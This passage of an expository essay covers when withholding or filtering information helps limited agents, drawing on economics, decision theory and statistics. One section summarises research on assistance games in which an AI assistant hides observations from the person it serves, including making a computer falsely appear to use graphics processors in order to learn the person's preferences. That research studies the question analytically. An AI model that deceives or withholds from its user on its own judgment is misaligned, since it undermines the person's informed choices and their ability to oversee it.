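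No other plan does better. If the agent reads six address bits and two of the sixteen remaining candidates, it is right about 53% of the time. If it spends all eight reads on the address, it has to toss a coin. In general, an agent with r reads, for r from 1 to 11, is right at best with probability

1/2 + 2^(r − 12)

so each extra read doubles its edge over guessing.

Suppose a filter looks up the address and passes on only the bit found there. Any agent with at least one read is then always right. The filter raises the payoff by 0.4375 for an agent with 8 reads and by 0.25 for an agent with 10. It adds nothing for an agent with 11, which can run the filter itself. (This is the closure condition again.)

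The filter could do just part of the computation by reading three bits of the address, removing them, and deleting the seven-eighths of the data that they rule out. That leaves a 7-bit address and 128 data bits, so 8 reads are enough.

The filter also doesn't have to be accurate to help. If it picks a wrong bit with probability e, the agent is right with probability 1 − e/2. An agent with 8 reads is better off with the filtered bit unless e exceeds 7/8, while an agent with 11 reads is worse off with it if e is above zero.

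Charging for reads gives similar results. In an example from Halpern and Pass, an agent pays for each noisy signal it reads in a series. Eventually another signal isn't worth its price and the agent ignores the rest, so early evidence counts for more than later evidence. In the address example, suppose the bet pays $1 and each read costs 1 cent. The agent nets 89 cents if it reads 11 bits of the raw record, or 99 cents if it reads the single filtered bit. At 5 cents a read, the 11 reads cost 55 cents but raise its expected winnings by only 50 cents, so it ignores the raw record and guesses, which earns 50 cents on average. With the filtered bit, it nets 95 cents.

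Reporting everything can also be a bad choice when senders are penalized for long messages. *Algorithmic Rationality* gives an example with two players who each hold a long binary number. The numbers are either identical or differ in all but at most k places, and the players win a prize if they can tell which. The first k + 1 digits of each number are enough, since numbers that match in k + 1 places must be identical. If sending more digits than that forfeits the prize, the players can win by sending this extract but not by sending the full numbers. The extract is fixed in advance, so choosing it requires no understanding of the contents, and it helps only because longer messages are penalized.

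### Signals that are hard to interpret

The address example is hard because the record is long. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (August 2026), Liu proves that even a one-bit signal can be too hard to interpret.

Blackwell's framework starts from a table that gives the chance of each signal in each state. Liu points out that people often know how a signal is produced but don't have this table. An investor may understand how a firm's condition, bookkeeping and audit produce its published accounts, but not know how likely these particular accounts would be if the firm were in trouble.

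In Liu's model, a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) takes the state and some random coin tosses as input and outputs a string of bits, the signal. The agent receives the signal and a description of the circuit, and must choose an action. The states, actions, payoffs and prior beliefs stay fixed, so only the circuit and the signal can grow. A method counts as *tractable* if its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the combined length of the signal and the circuit's description.

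Liu's first theorem is that no tractable method always chooses the best action, unless one action is best in every state, in which case the agent has no use for the signal. The theorem assumes P ≠ PP, which computer scientists generally believe but nobody has proved. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a tractable method can answer, and PP includes questions such as whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the possible settings of its variables.

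The proof turns such a formula into a circuit with only two possible signals. After one of them, the agent's belief falls very near the point where two actions are equally good. The belief is on one side of that point if the formula is true for more than half of the possible assignments to its variables, and on the other side if not. An agent that always picked the better action would therefore reveal which case holds.

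With 50 variables, the belief may differ by less than one part in a million billion from the point where the two actions are equally good, so the worse action is almost as good as the better one. This theorem alone is therefore a poor reason to expect trouble in practice.

Liu therefore also studies approximate choice. In a guessing game with two equally likely states that pays 2 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, an agent that always says yes earns at least half of the best possible payoff after every signal. Liu proves that no tractable deterministic method can guarantee more than half after every signal. The proof needs a stronger but also standard assumption, P ≠ NP. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check.

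Two signals are again enough. The circuit contains one formula for each state and raises an alarm when its coin tosses make the formula for the actual state true. If only one of the formulas can be true, the alarm reveals the state, but the agent must first find out which formula that is. Such an alarm might go off once in a million billion runs, so the agent could simulate the circuit for years without seeing one. The guarantee still requires a good answer if the alarm goes off.

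An agent can neglect such rare signals and still meet a guarantee about its *average* payoff. In the same game, an agent that ignores the signal earns 1.5 on average, 75% of the most anyone could earn. If the number of possible signals is unlimited, no tractable method can guarantee more than 75% of what an ideal agent would earn from the same circuit, even if it uses randomness and may occasionally fail. This result relies on a still stronger assumption, BPP ≠ SZK, which Liu describes as widely believed because several cryptographic systems depend on it.

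If the number of possible signals is bounded, the agent can run the circuit many times in each state, count how often each signal appears, and use the counts in place of the missing table. Suppose it wants at least 95% of the ideal average payoff in this game and will accept a 1% chance of falling short. By Liu's formula, about 4,800 runs in each state are enough if there are two possible signals, and about 500,000 if there are a thousand. If the signal is a string of 100 bits that can take any value, counting fails because most of the signals the agent meets will never have appeared in its simulations. Liu leaves open whether a method without randomness could do as well when there are few possible signals.

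Liu does not discuss filters, but several conclusions about them seem to follow. A circuit with a filter attached to its output is still a circuit. If the filter merges signals until only a few are left, the agent can use simulation to learn what they mean and get close, on average, to the best payoff that the *filtered* signal allows. That payoff may still be low if the filter merged signals that require different actions.

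Merging signals does not, in general, make it possible to guarantee a good response after every signal, because Liu's hard cases already have only two signals. Sorting a thousand kinds of alarm into "alarm" and "no alarm" helps an agent that wants to do well on average, but an agent that must respond well to every alarm, however rare, may still face an intractable problem.

It also seems to follow that no tractable method can design good filters for every circuit. Suppose such a method could take any circuit and build a fast filter that has a few possible outputs and keeps nearly all of the original value. The agent could then build the filter, simulate the filtered circuit and earn nearly the ideal payoff on average, which Liu's theorem rules out. Designing a good filter therefore requires either using some particular feature of the circuit or having more computing power than the agent.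 However, Liu's results are about the worst case, and many real signals have a structure that makes them easy to interpret.

### Agents with little memory

An agent that receives its signals one at a time has to store what it has learned so far. In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Hellman and Cover gave such an agent a memory with m possible states. The fact it wants to know has two possible values and never changes. After each signal the agent moves to a new memory state, perhaps with some randomness, and it bases its guess on the memory state alone. An ideal agent would eventually be certain of the answer. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the lowest long-run error rate that the limited agent can approach is

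1 / (1 + γ^((m − 1)/2))

A signal's likelihood ratio is its chance under one possibility divided by its chance under the other, and γ is the highest of these ratios divided by the lowest. For a signal that is right 60% of the time, the ratios are 1.5 and 1/1.5, so γ is 2.25. At that value, two memory states give an error rate of 40%, three give 31%, and ten give 2.5%.

The formula includes nothing else about the signals, so weaker signals don't affect the lowest achievable error rate. Suppose an agent has two memory states. Half the signals it receives are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, and it can tell which kind it is getting. If it always records the latest signal, it is wrong 25% of the time. If it records only the latest strong signal, it is wrong 10% of the time, which is the lowest rate the formula allows. Recording weak signals hurts this agent because it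 can store one only by overwriting a better one, whereas an ideal agent would add each weak signal to everything it already knew.

A filter that deletes weak signals greatly helps an agent that always records the latest signal, but it doesn't help an agent that already ignores weak signals. A filter that combines signals can help even an agent of the second kind. Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time, so that an agent with two memory states is wrong at least 40% of the time. A filter with a larger memory could pass on only the majority signal from each batch of 101. The majority is right about 98% of the time, so the same agent would be wrong about 2% of the time.

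To approach the best error rate with more than two memory states, an agent generally has to ignore most signals that contradict a firmly held answer. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) describes a memory with two extreme states, one for each answer, and a middle state. When an agent at an extreme receives a contrary signal, it moves to the middle only with a small probability. From the middle, it moves to the extreme favoured by the next signal. The error rate falls as the probability of leaving an extreme gets smaller, but if that probability is zero, the agent can never leave the first extreme it reaches, so no memory achieves the best error rate exactly.

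Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, finds similar "stickiness" in an agent that receives signals until a random time and then makes one decision. Such an agent can look closed-minded even though it is making the best use of a small memory.

When there are more than two possibilities, an agent may do best to ignore some of them. Leung gives an example with three equally likely possibilities, three memory states and three signals, each of which is twice as likely under the possibility it points to as under either of the others. An agent that always guesses the possibility its latest signal points to is right 50% of the time. If it never guesses the third possibility and uses its whole memory to distinguish the first two, it is right 53% of the time. By Leung's formulas, ignoring the third possibility no longer helps once each signal is more than three times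 as likely under the possibility it points to as under either of the others.

Leung also considers an agent that stores its most recent signals in full. With 1,024 memory states, it can hold ten signals if each has two possible values, two if each has 32, and only one if each has 1,024. Suppose each signal consists of nine irrelevant bits and one bit that is right 60% of the time. The agent can then remember only one signal and is right 60% of the time. If a filter removes the irrelevant bits, it can remember ten signals and go with the majority, which is right about 73% of the time. An agent with a better-designed memory would drop the irrelevant bits itself.

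### Whether more memory can hurt

In Hellman and Cover's model, where the state of the world never changes, an extra memory state always lowers the best achievable error rate. Wilson (2014) proves in the *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* that it also strictly raises the payoff in Wilson's model, under a condition on the signals and the chance of stopping. Monte and Said (2013) find in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World* that an extra memory state need not help when the state of the world can change.

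The agent might be a firm that decides each month whether to make a product, without directly seeing whether demand is high or low. Demand switches between the two with probability α each month. The right action pays 1 with probability p and the wrong action with probability 1 − p, so each payoff is also a signal about demand that is right with probability p. If α is at least p(1 − p), an agent that follows only the latest signal does as well in the long run as an ideal agent that remembers everything. For signals that are right 80% of the time, this happens when demand has at least a 16% chance of switching each month.

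Below that level older signals are worth something, but one more memory state may still be useless. Monte and Said's formulas give these long-run average payoffs when signals are right 80% of the time and the state changes in one month out of eight:

| Memory | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Two states, following the latest signal | 0.680 |
| Three states, moving one step per signal | 0.679 |
| Four states, moving one step per signal | 0.684 |

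When an agent has three memory states, it has no idea which action is right in the middle one. Passing through that state protects the agent against misleading signals but slows its reaction to a change in the world, and here the delay outweighs the protection. With four memory states, in every state the agent favors one action over the other.

A third memory state is therefore worth nothing to an agent that can leave it unused, and its value is negative if the agent has to use all three. The loss is very small, though, and by the same formulas an agent that rarely uses the third state can get as close to 0.680 as it likes. Monte and Said compare only memories that treat the two possibilities symmetrically and never move against the latest signal, so the example illustrates how extra capacity can hurt but is little evidence of how often it does.

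Forgetting does not by itself make information harmful. In *What You Earn from What You Learn* (October 2026), Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues study decisions made over several steps by an agent that may forget what it saw or did earlier. They group the points in a decision tree that the agent can't tell apart. Better information or memory splits some of these groups. They prove that, for a single decision maker, splitting a group never lowers the best achievable payoff, because the agent can still follow any earlier strategy by acting the same way in both parts.

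One measure of a split's value is the largest factor by which it can multiply the agent's payoff, when all payoffs are non-negative. This factor is always at least 1. It is 2 for a used-car buyer who learns whether a car is good or bad and would otherwise have to make the same choice for both kinds.

Berker and colleagues exclude *absentmindedness*, in which an agent passes through the same decision point twice without noticing. The same argument appears to work there, because the agent could keep its old odds of each action in both parts. They note that better recall can hurt in games with several players, but extra information can hurt a lone agent that forgets only if something also prevents it from acting as it did before. Their model has no such restriction, whereas Monte and Said's agent faces one when it has to use every memory state.

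## Inattentive agents and agents who update wrongly

Withholding some information can improve the decisions of an agent whose only limitation is that paying attention takes effort, even though the agent can leave a report unread. Withholding information can also help an agent that reads everything but draws the wrong conclusions, or one that draws the right conclusions but makes mistakes when acting on them.

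### Paying for attention

Economists' main model of limited attention is *rational inattention*. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and the mathematics to the economist Christopher Sims. In this model all the information is available, and the agent can learn any part of it as precisely as it likes, but learning more takes more attention. The agent chooses what to learn and then acts sensibly on what it has learned.

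Formally, the agent chooses the chance of each action y in each state x to maximise

expected payoff − λ I(y; x)

where I is Shannon's mutual information and λ is the price of attention. The formula can leave out signals because an agent that paid to tell apart two signals leading to the same action would be wasting its effort. When all the actions look equally good in advance, the solution is a *logit* rule:

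P(y | x) = e^(u(y, x)/λ) / Σ_z e^(u(z, x)/λ)

The agent usually takes the best action, and it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake or the penalty on attention, λ, is smaller. In the yes-or-no guessing game, with information measured in nats, the agent is right 73% of the time if λ is 1. Its expected payoff is 0.62 after subtracting 0.11 for attention, compared with 0.5 for a blind guess. If λ is 0.5, it is right 88% of the time.

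In this model, the effort of paying attention depends on how much the agent learns about the state, regardless of the document's length. In the earlier example, a filter helped the reader with eight reads by doing some of the reading. Here, whatever the agent could learn from a filtered document, it could learn from the original with the same effort, so a filter only removes options. It therefore cannot raise the agent's payoff net of effort. It can still improve the agent's decisions, which other people may care about more than the agent's effort.

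### A teacher who withholds answers

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a principal who wants the agent to decide well but does not count the agent's effort. They prove that full disclosure is best in every decision problem only if there are just two states, and so a single issue to learn about.

With two states, the agent can only learn how likely one is compared with the other. It may learn less than the principal would like, but it has no other distinction to learn instead, so withholding information doesn't help. With three states, the agent also chooses which states to tell apart, and it may choose a distinction that takes less effort over one that is more useful. By withholding the information needed for the easier distinction, the principal can push the agent toward the more useful one.

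*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) analyzes this problem using an exam. The answer θ to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). A student responds with any number a from −1 to 1 and loses (a − θ)² points, so the best response is the average of θ under the student's beliefs. Attention lowers the student's utility by κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after learning, where a belief is a list of three probabilities, one for each value of θ. The teacher cares only about the score.

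The student will make the effort to tell two messages apart if the responses they lead to differ by at least √κ times the distance between the beliefs they lead to. Suppose κ is 1 and the three answers are equally likely. Being certain the answer is "true" and being certain it is "false" are beliefs about 1.41 apart, and the responses differ by 2, so the student will distinguish them. Being certain the answer is "uncertain" is also about 1.41 away from being certain it is "true", but the responses differ by only 1, which is too little to justify the effort.

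If the teacher discloses everything, the student therefore learns only which way to lean. Half of the uncertain questions end up on each side, and the student responds with 2/3 or −2/3. The squared error is 1/9 on questions with a definite answer and 4/9 on uncertain ones, so the average is

2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 2/9, or about 0.222

The teacher's best policy at this cost is to present every uncertain question as true, and the student knows that the teacher does this. When the teacher presents a question as false, it is certainly false, so the student responds with −1 and makes no error. When the teacher presents a question as true, it is equally likely to be true or uncertain, so the student responds with 1/2 and has a squared error of 1/4. The average is now

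1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 0.167

The student now finds it worthwhile to give the task full attention, because the two responses are 1.5 apart and the beliefs are only 1.22 apart. The policy works by removing the lazy option of splitting the uncertain questions evenly between both sides.

The teacher's policy reduces the student's error by getting them to pay more attention than they would under full disclosure, but it leaves them worse off overall. Under full disclosure, the error and the attention cost are both 2/9, for a total loss of 4/9. Under the teacher's policy, the error falls to 1/6 but the attention cost rises to 1/3, for a total loss of 1/2.

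The model's formulas give these average squared errors for other attention costs, still with the three answers equally likely:

| κ | Teacher's best policy | Error if the teacher discloses everything | Error under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Disclose everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Present 7% of the true and false questions as uncertain | 0.222 | 0.045 |
| 1 | Present all uncertain questions as true | 0.222 | 0.167 |
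| 1.75 | Present 83% of uncertain questions as true and the rest as false | 0.222 | 0.200 |

When κ is above 2, the student ignores everything. Hiding information helps most when learning everything is only slightly too much effort for the student. At a κ of 0.6, hiding 7% of the definite answers removes four-fifths of the error.

Which information to hide depends on how attention works. Lipnowski and colleagues contrast their model with one by Bloedel and Segal, in which the agent spends effort on deciphering the principal's message rather than on learning about the state. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* summarises a related model in which a well-meaning sender withholds details about the most extreme states and gives a firm recommendation in those states. The receiver then attends more closely to cases with medium stakes and decides better overall.

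### Keeping evidence from a jury

Judges in common-law countries can keep relevant evidence from a jury. In the United States, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. The usual defence of such rules is that jurors give some kinds of evidence too much weight. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) shows that exclusion can also help a juror who reasons perfectly but finds evidence tiring to examine.

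In one example, a juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles an hour, when any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict. One piece of evidence shows whether the speed was below 20, and examining it takes effort equivalent to losing 5 points. Another shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50, and examining it takes effort equivalent to losing 35 points.

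| What the juror examines | Wrong verdicts | Effort | Juror's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| The cheap evidence | 30% | 5 | 35 |
| The costly evidence | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | 40 |

If the judge admits all the evidence, the juror examines only the evidence that takes less effort and is wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes that evidence, the juror prefers examining the harder evidence to guessing, and the error rate falls to 10%. The juror loses 10 more than before, but Lester and colleagues assume that one juror's effort matters little to society compared with a correct verdict.

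Improving the evidence can make the verdict worse. Suppose the easier piece of evidence to examine shows only whether the speed was below 10. The juror's total loss is then 45 with either piece alone and 40 with both, so the juror examines both and is always right. If a better investigation extends the easier piece to also cover speeds between 10 and 20, the juror stops after reading it and is wrong 30% of the time. The judge can reduce the error rate to 10% by excluding the improved evidence, but cannot return it to zero.

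Exclusion helps here because the two pieces of evidence are *substitutes*: each is worth less once the juror knows the other. Evidence is *complementary* when each piece is worth at least as much alongside the others as alone. Lester and colleagues prove that exclusion cannot improve the verdict if all the evidence is complementary and examining more of it never makes the next piece harder to examine, assuming that an indifferent juror picks the more informative option. The two coins whose product is the state are complementary, because either is useless alone but together they reveal the state. In a trial, each side's evidence may fit together into a story, but it often substitutes for the other side's evidence. A filter that works by redirecting attention therefore has to remove evidence that the juror would otherwise have examined instead of better evidence.

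Lester and colleagues prefer this account to one based on biased jurors. They argue that if jurors are irrational, it is hard to say where sensible updating ends and bias begins, or what makes one piece of evidence better than another. They also think bias wouldn't explain why continental European courts developed no similar rules. These are good reasons to want a tidy model, but they don't show that jurors weigh evidence correctly, and Lester and colleagues don't claim that jurors do. *Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* gives another reason to exclude evidence. A litigant with private information chooses what to disclose, so even hard evidence may mislead.

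### Overreaction and underreaction

An agent with unlimited attention can still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a statement is true and loses 3 if it is false, and the two are equally likely. The bet is worth taking only if the agent is more than 75% sure that the statement is true, so an agent with no further information declines the bet and earns 0.

Now the agent sees a report that is right 60% of the time but that it takes to be right 80% of the time. When the report reads "true", the agent believes the bet is worth

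0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

and takes it. The bet is really worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

The report reads "true" half the time, and the agent abstains when it doesn't, so seeing the report lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.3. An agent that knew the true accuracy would abstain either way and lose nothing.

Blocking the report saves the agent 0.3, and so does adding noise to it. If a filter flips one report in ten and the agent knows this, the agent thinks the noisy report is right 74% of the time, which is just too low for it to bet. Labeling the report with its true accuracy would also work, and would preserve any value the report has for other decisions.

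Underreacting to information does less damage than overreacting. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, cites earlier proofs that information is never worse than none for an agent whose updated belief always lies between its starting belief and the correct one. Such an agent may miss a good opportunity, but it would have missed it without the information too. Information can lead an agent that overreacts to act when it shouldn't, and Whitmeyer notes that the resulting losses can be arbitrarily large in some decision problems.

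Even so, an underreacting agent can do worse with more information than with less. In Whitmeyer's example, a risky action pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, so it is worth taking when the probability of the good state is above 60%. The agent starts with a belief of 50% and always moves it only half as far as it should. A detailed signal takes the correct belief to 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, each equally likely. A coarser signal combines the upper two cases, and the correct belief is then 75%.

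After the coarse high signal, the agent raises its estimate to 62.5% and correctly acts, earning an average payoff of 5. With the detailed signal, the middle value raises its estimate only to 56.25%, so it fails to act when it should, and its average payoff falls to about 4.58. An ideal agent would earn 5 with either signal. Merging "likely" with "very likely" helps this agent because the merged signal is strong enough to make it act despite its caution.

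Whitmeyer calls an updating rule *Blackwell monotone* if an agent that follows it never does worse with a more informative experiment than with a garbling of it, in any decision problem. The rule is *strictly* monotone if, in addition, whenever one experiment is strictly more informative than another, the agent does strictly better with it in at least one problem. In both definitions, the agent chooses using its own beliefs, but its expected payoff is calculated with the true probabilities.

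The main theorem covers rules under which the agent's belief is a fixed function of the correct belief, whatever experiment produced it. Bayes' rule is the only strictly monotone rule of this kind. With three or more states, the only continuous rules that are weakly monotone are Bayes' rule and complete stubbornness, in which the agent holds the same belief whatever it sees.

With two states, another family of exceptions consists of agents who update correctly but keep their beliefs within fixed limits, such as 10% and 90%. More information does these agents no harm, though it may be useless to them. Those limits make no difference to an agent who acts when the probability exceeds 75%, but if the threshold is 95%, the agent never acts, however good the signal.

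The theorem also needs the function to be fixed. Whitmeyer constructs a different strictly monotone rule in which the limits on belief loosen as the experiment becomes more informative. We can exclude rules like this one by requiring that the agent doesn't change its mind after an empty signal and that its response to a signal depends only on how likely that signal was in each state.

For every other fixed and continuous distortion, there is thus some decision problem in which a garbled signal is strictly better. But the theorem covers all possible decision problems, and an agent with a mild bias may face only ones in which more information helps. Whether a filter would help that agent depends on the decisions it actually makes.

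Some people distort their beliefs because the truth is unpleasant. *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning* (Deimen and Rivera Mora, 2026) models an agent who first updates correctly, then chooses a belief to hold and has to act consistently with it. The agent's payoff can depend on the belief itself, as when a patient suffers from expecting bad news. More information never hurts an agent who can choose any belief. If the choice is restricted, more information is guaranteed to be harmless exactly when the set of beliefs the agent can choose never shrinks as the evidence rules out more states.

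The natural restriction that people cannot believe what the evidence has disproved does not meet this criterion. Each time evidence rules something out, a person has fewer beliefs to choose from, so a conclusive diagnosis may leave a patient worse off. Deimen and Rivera Mora prove that more accurate medical tests still never hurt such a patient as long as every result remains possible in every state.

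### People who choose noisily

A person may also interpret the evidence correctly and then make a careless choice. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI assistant that shares a person's goals would ever hide observations from that person. In an *assistance game*, the person and the assistant receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the preferences behind it. The assistant *interferes* with observations if it chooses an action that gives the person a less informative signal than another action with the same effects on the world would have given.

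If the person chooses optimally and the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, some optimal plan involves no interference. An assistant with private information may need to interfere to pass it on. For example, it might shorten a list of available software versions by deleting the ones it knows are incompatible with the person's machine. The person learns something new from the shortened list if they know how the assistant shortened it. Like the summariser that looks things up, this assistant uses other data, so the gain doesn't depend on the person's limits.

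Emmons and colleagues find another motive when the assistant needs to learn what the person wants. Suppose the person has to pick one of two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant could make one look as if it were built around graphics processors, to see which kind the person picks. This motive disappears if the person can tell the assistant which kind they prefer.

The motive relevant to bounded agents is noise in the person's choices. Emmons and colleagues use the *Boltzmann* model, in which the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(β × expected payoff). A higher β means fewer mistakes. They prove that for every β above zero, there is a game in which neither side has private information and the best assistant for a person with that β always interferes.

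In their example, a person must run a computer command with one of two options, called flags. The worse flag is worth 0. The better flag is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and each flag is equally likely to be the better one. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which indicates only which flag is better. A person who never made mistakes would earn 4 on average with either the manual page or the summary.

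With the summary, a person with a β of 1 always sees a choice between an expected 4 and 0. The chance of picking the better flag is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98.2%, so the average payoff is

4 × 0.982 = 3.93

With the full page, the person sees a choice between 1 and 0 half the time, and gets it right only 73.1% of the time. The other half of the time it is a choice between 7 and 0, which the person gets right 99.9% of the time:

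1/2 × 1 × 0.731 + 1/2 × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86

In this example, the full page does harm because it shows the person when little is at stake, and the person then becomes careless. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation does not depend on the page's length.

This carelessness may be a sensible way to save effort. The Boltzmann rule with a β of 1 is the same as the logit rule of rational inattention with a λ of 1 when both options look equally good in advance, as the two flags do. If the person is saving effort in this way, their payoff minus the effort of attention is about 3.46 with the full page and 3.33 with the summary. Like the teacher, the assistant then improves the choice by making the person work harder. If the slips are instead accidents that save no effort, the summary is a real improvement.

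### What the person who filters has to know

In each of these examples, whoever chooses the filter knows the agent's weakness. A wrong guess about that weakness can turn the benefit into a loss. If the teacher expects a κ of 1 and merges the uncertain questions with the true ones, but the student's κ is 0.4, the policy raises the error from 0 to 0.167, because the student would have learned every answer under full disclosure. If the teacher instead expects a κ of 0.6 and disguises 7% of the definite answers, a student whose κ is 1 won't pay full attention to what remains. The error is then about 0.28, compared with 0.222 under full disclosure.

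The result of the flags example reverses if the person is noisier than the assistant expects. With a β of 0.1, the average payoff is about 2.39 with the summary and 2.60 with the full page. Someone this noisy needs to know when the stakes are high, because only high stakes improve their choices much. Similarly, blocking the 60% report raises the overconfident bettor's payoff by 0.3, but if the report really were right 80% of the time, blocking it would lower the payoff by 0.1.

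The agent also has to understand the filter. If the student didn't know that the teacher had relabelled the uncertain questions and took "true" at face value, the average error would be 1/3, twice what it is when the student knows. Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities when the assistant hides things, although the person is less certain.

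A filterer's knowledge of the agent's flaws doesn't protect the agent if the two have different goals. Suppose an online shop gains from every sale, and 30% of its products are good. A good product is worth 1 to a buyer and a bad one is worth −1, so a buyer who could tell them apart would gain 0.3 on average. The shop can instead give the same quality badge to all the good products and three-sevenths of the bad ones. A product with a badge is then equally likely to be good or bad, so a perfectly rational buyer is just willing to buy it. If the buyer does, the shop sells 60% of its products instead of 30%, and the buyer gains nothing on average.

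*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies such badges when buyers choose noisily. A noisy buyer who is exactly indifferent buys only half the time, so the shop does better with a more selective badge that makes buying clearly worthwhile. The noisier the buyer, the more information the shop should reveal. Buyers benefit too, but only because revealing more happens to serve the shop's interests. The paper also gives an example in which a noisy buyer prefers a garbled signal, so revealing more doesn't always help buyers.

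They calculate how much the shop can lose by not knowing how noisy its buyers are. With a badge designed for perfectly rational buyers, the shop may earn as little as 50% of what it could earn if it knew the noise level. With a badge designed to do well at every level of noise, it always earns at least 89.96% of that amount. The second badge can always be made to reveal at least as much as the first, and buyers are then no worse off at any level of noise. So a filterer may not need to know the agent's flaws exactly, though the 89.96% guarantee covers only the shop's payoff.

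Requiring full disclosure doesn't solve the problem of hostile aims either. According to *Attention Manipulation* (2017), a firm that has to disclose everything may deliberately bury unwelcome facts among irrelevant ones. An inattentive reader may then learn no more than if the firm had left the unwelcome ones out. A filter chosen by someone on the reader's side could help, but the reader would have to trust that person's aims and their judgment of what the reader is likely to miss.

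## Learning algorithms given fewer features or coarser states

A loan officer usually works from an existing scorecard, but a learning algorithm has to build one from past cases. When there are few cases, some irrelevant features will match the outcomes by chance, and the algorithm will assign them points. Removing those features before training prevents this mistake.

### Trunk's example

*A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) gives a simple case in which every feature, or column of the data, carries some information, yet adding features eventually ruins the learner's decisions.

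An item belongs to one of two equally likely classes, and the learner sees d features of it. Each feature is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The i-th feature averages 1/√i in the first class and −1/√i in the second. The gap between the class averages is therefore a tenth as large for the hundredth feature as for the first.

A learner that knows these averages does best to multiply each feature by its average in the first class, add up the results, and choose the first class if the total is positive. Its error rate is

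Q(√S), where S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. S grows slowly but without limit, so the error rate falls towards zero as features are added.

Now suppose the learner must estimate the averages from n labelled items, and then uses its estimates as if they were exact. Its error rate is about

Q( S / √((1 + 1/n) S + d/n) )

The numerator is the average total for an item of the first class, and the expression under the root is the variance of that total. The last term, d/n, comes from noise in the item multiplied by errors in the estimates. It grows by 1/n with every feature, while the i-th feature adds only 1/i to S, so the noise eventually outgrows the signal.

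| Features | Averages known | Estimated from 10 items | Estimated from 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 38% | 18% |

With 10 items, the error rate is lowest at about 20 features, where it is roughly 7%, and then climbs towards 50%. (The formula treats the total as normally distributed, which is inaccurate when there are very few features. With one feature and 10 items, the true error rate is about 16%, because the learner almost always gets the sign of the average right.)

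For a learner with 10 items and 1,000 features, a filter that passes on only the first 20 features would cut the error rate from 24% to about 7%. But whoever builds the filter has to know which features are strong. Deleting 500 of the 1,000 at random would raise the error rate to about 31%. In a repeat of Trunk's example on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, with the features in random order, the average error no longer rose as features were added. It ended at the same level as with the original order, but without first dipping below that level.

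Extra features do harm in Trunk's example because the learner treats noisy estimates as exact. Instead of dropping features, it could keep them all and give the weak ones less weight. The square of the i-th feature's average is 1/i, and the error in its estimate has a variance of 1/10. A learner that knows this in advance can multiply the i-th estimate by 10/(10 + i). Its error rate with all 1,000 features is then about 5%, lower than it can get by cutting off the list at any point. In a similar test by 37steps, shrinking the weak features also eliminated the rise in error.

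A more flexible learner may do worse. 37steps compared three standard methods on this problem with 25 examples of each class. The simplest, which estimates only the two class averages, beat the other two at every number of features. One of those two also estimates correlations between features and differences in their spread. The problem has none of these, but they appear by chance in a small sample.

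Hughes (1968), in *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*, calculated a classifier's accuracy averaged over all two-class problems with a given number of possible measurement values. For a fixed number of examples, this average first rose and then fell as the number of values increased. Many researchers still call this the Hughes effect.

The pattern is real, but Hughes's explanation of it does not hold. Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, traced the peak to comparing models that are not comparable. According to 37steps, Hughes's problems with more measurement values come from a different population and are not the same problems measured more finely, so the curves don't show what happens when someone adds a measurement to a given problem. Trunk's example avoids this flaw because the first ten features stay the same when the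 eleventh is added.

### How much data irrelevant features cost

Suppose every column in a table holds fair coin tosses, and a learner must find the one column that always equals the answer. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong columns. With 1,000 columns, about one wrong column survives ten examples by chance, and after 20 examples the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that none is left. With a million columns, 30 examples give the same confidence, so multiplying the number of columns by 1,000 adds only ten examples. The number of examples needed grows with the *logarithm* of the number of columns.

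Many standard methods need far more than this. Ng (2004) compared two versions of logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Both choose weights that fit the examples while penalising large weights to limit overfitting. L2 regularization penalises the sum of the squared weights, and L1 the sum of their absolute values.

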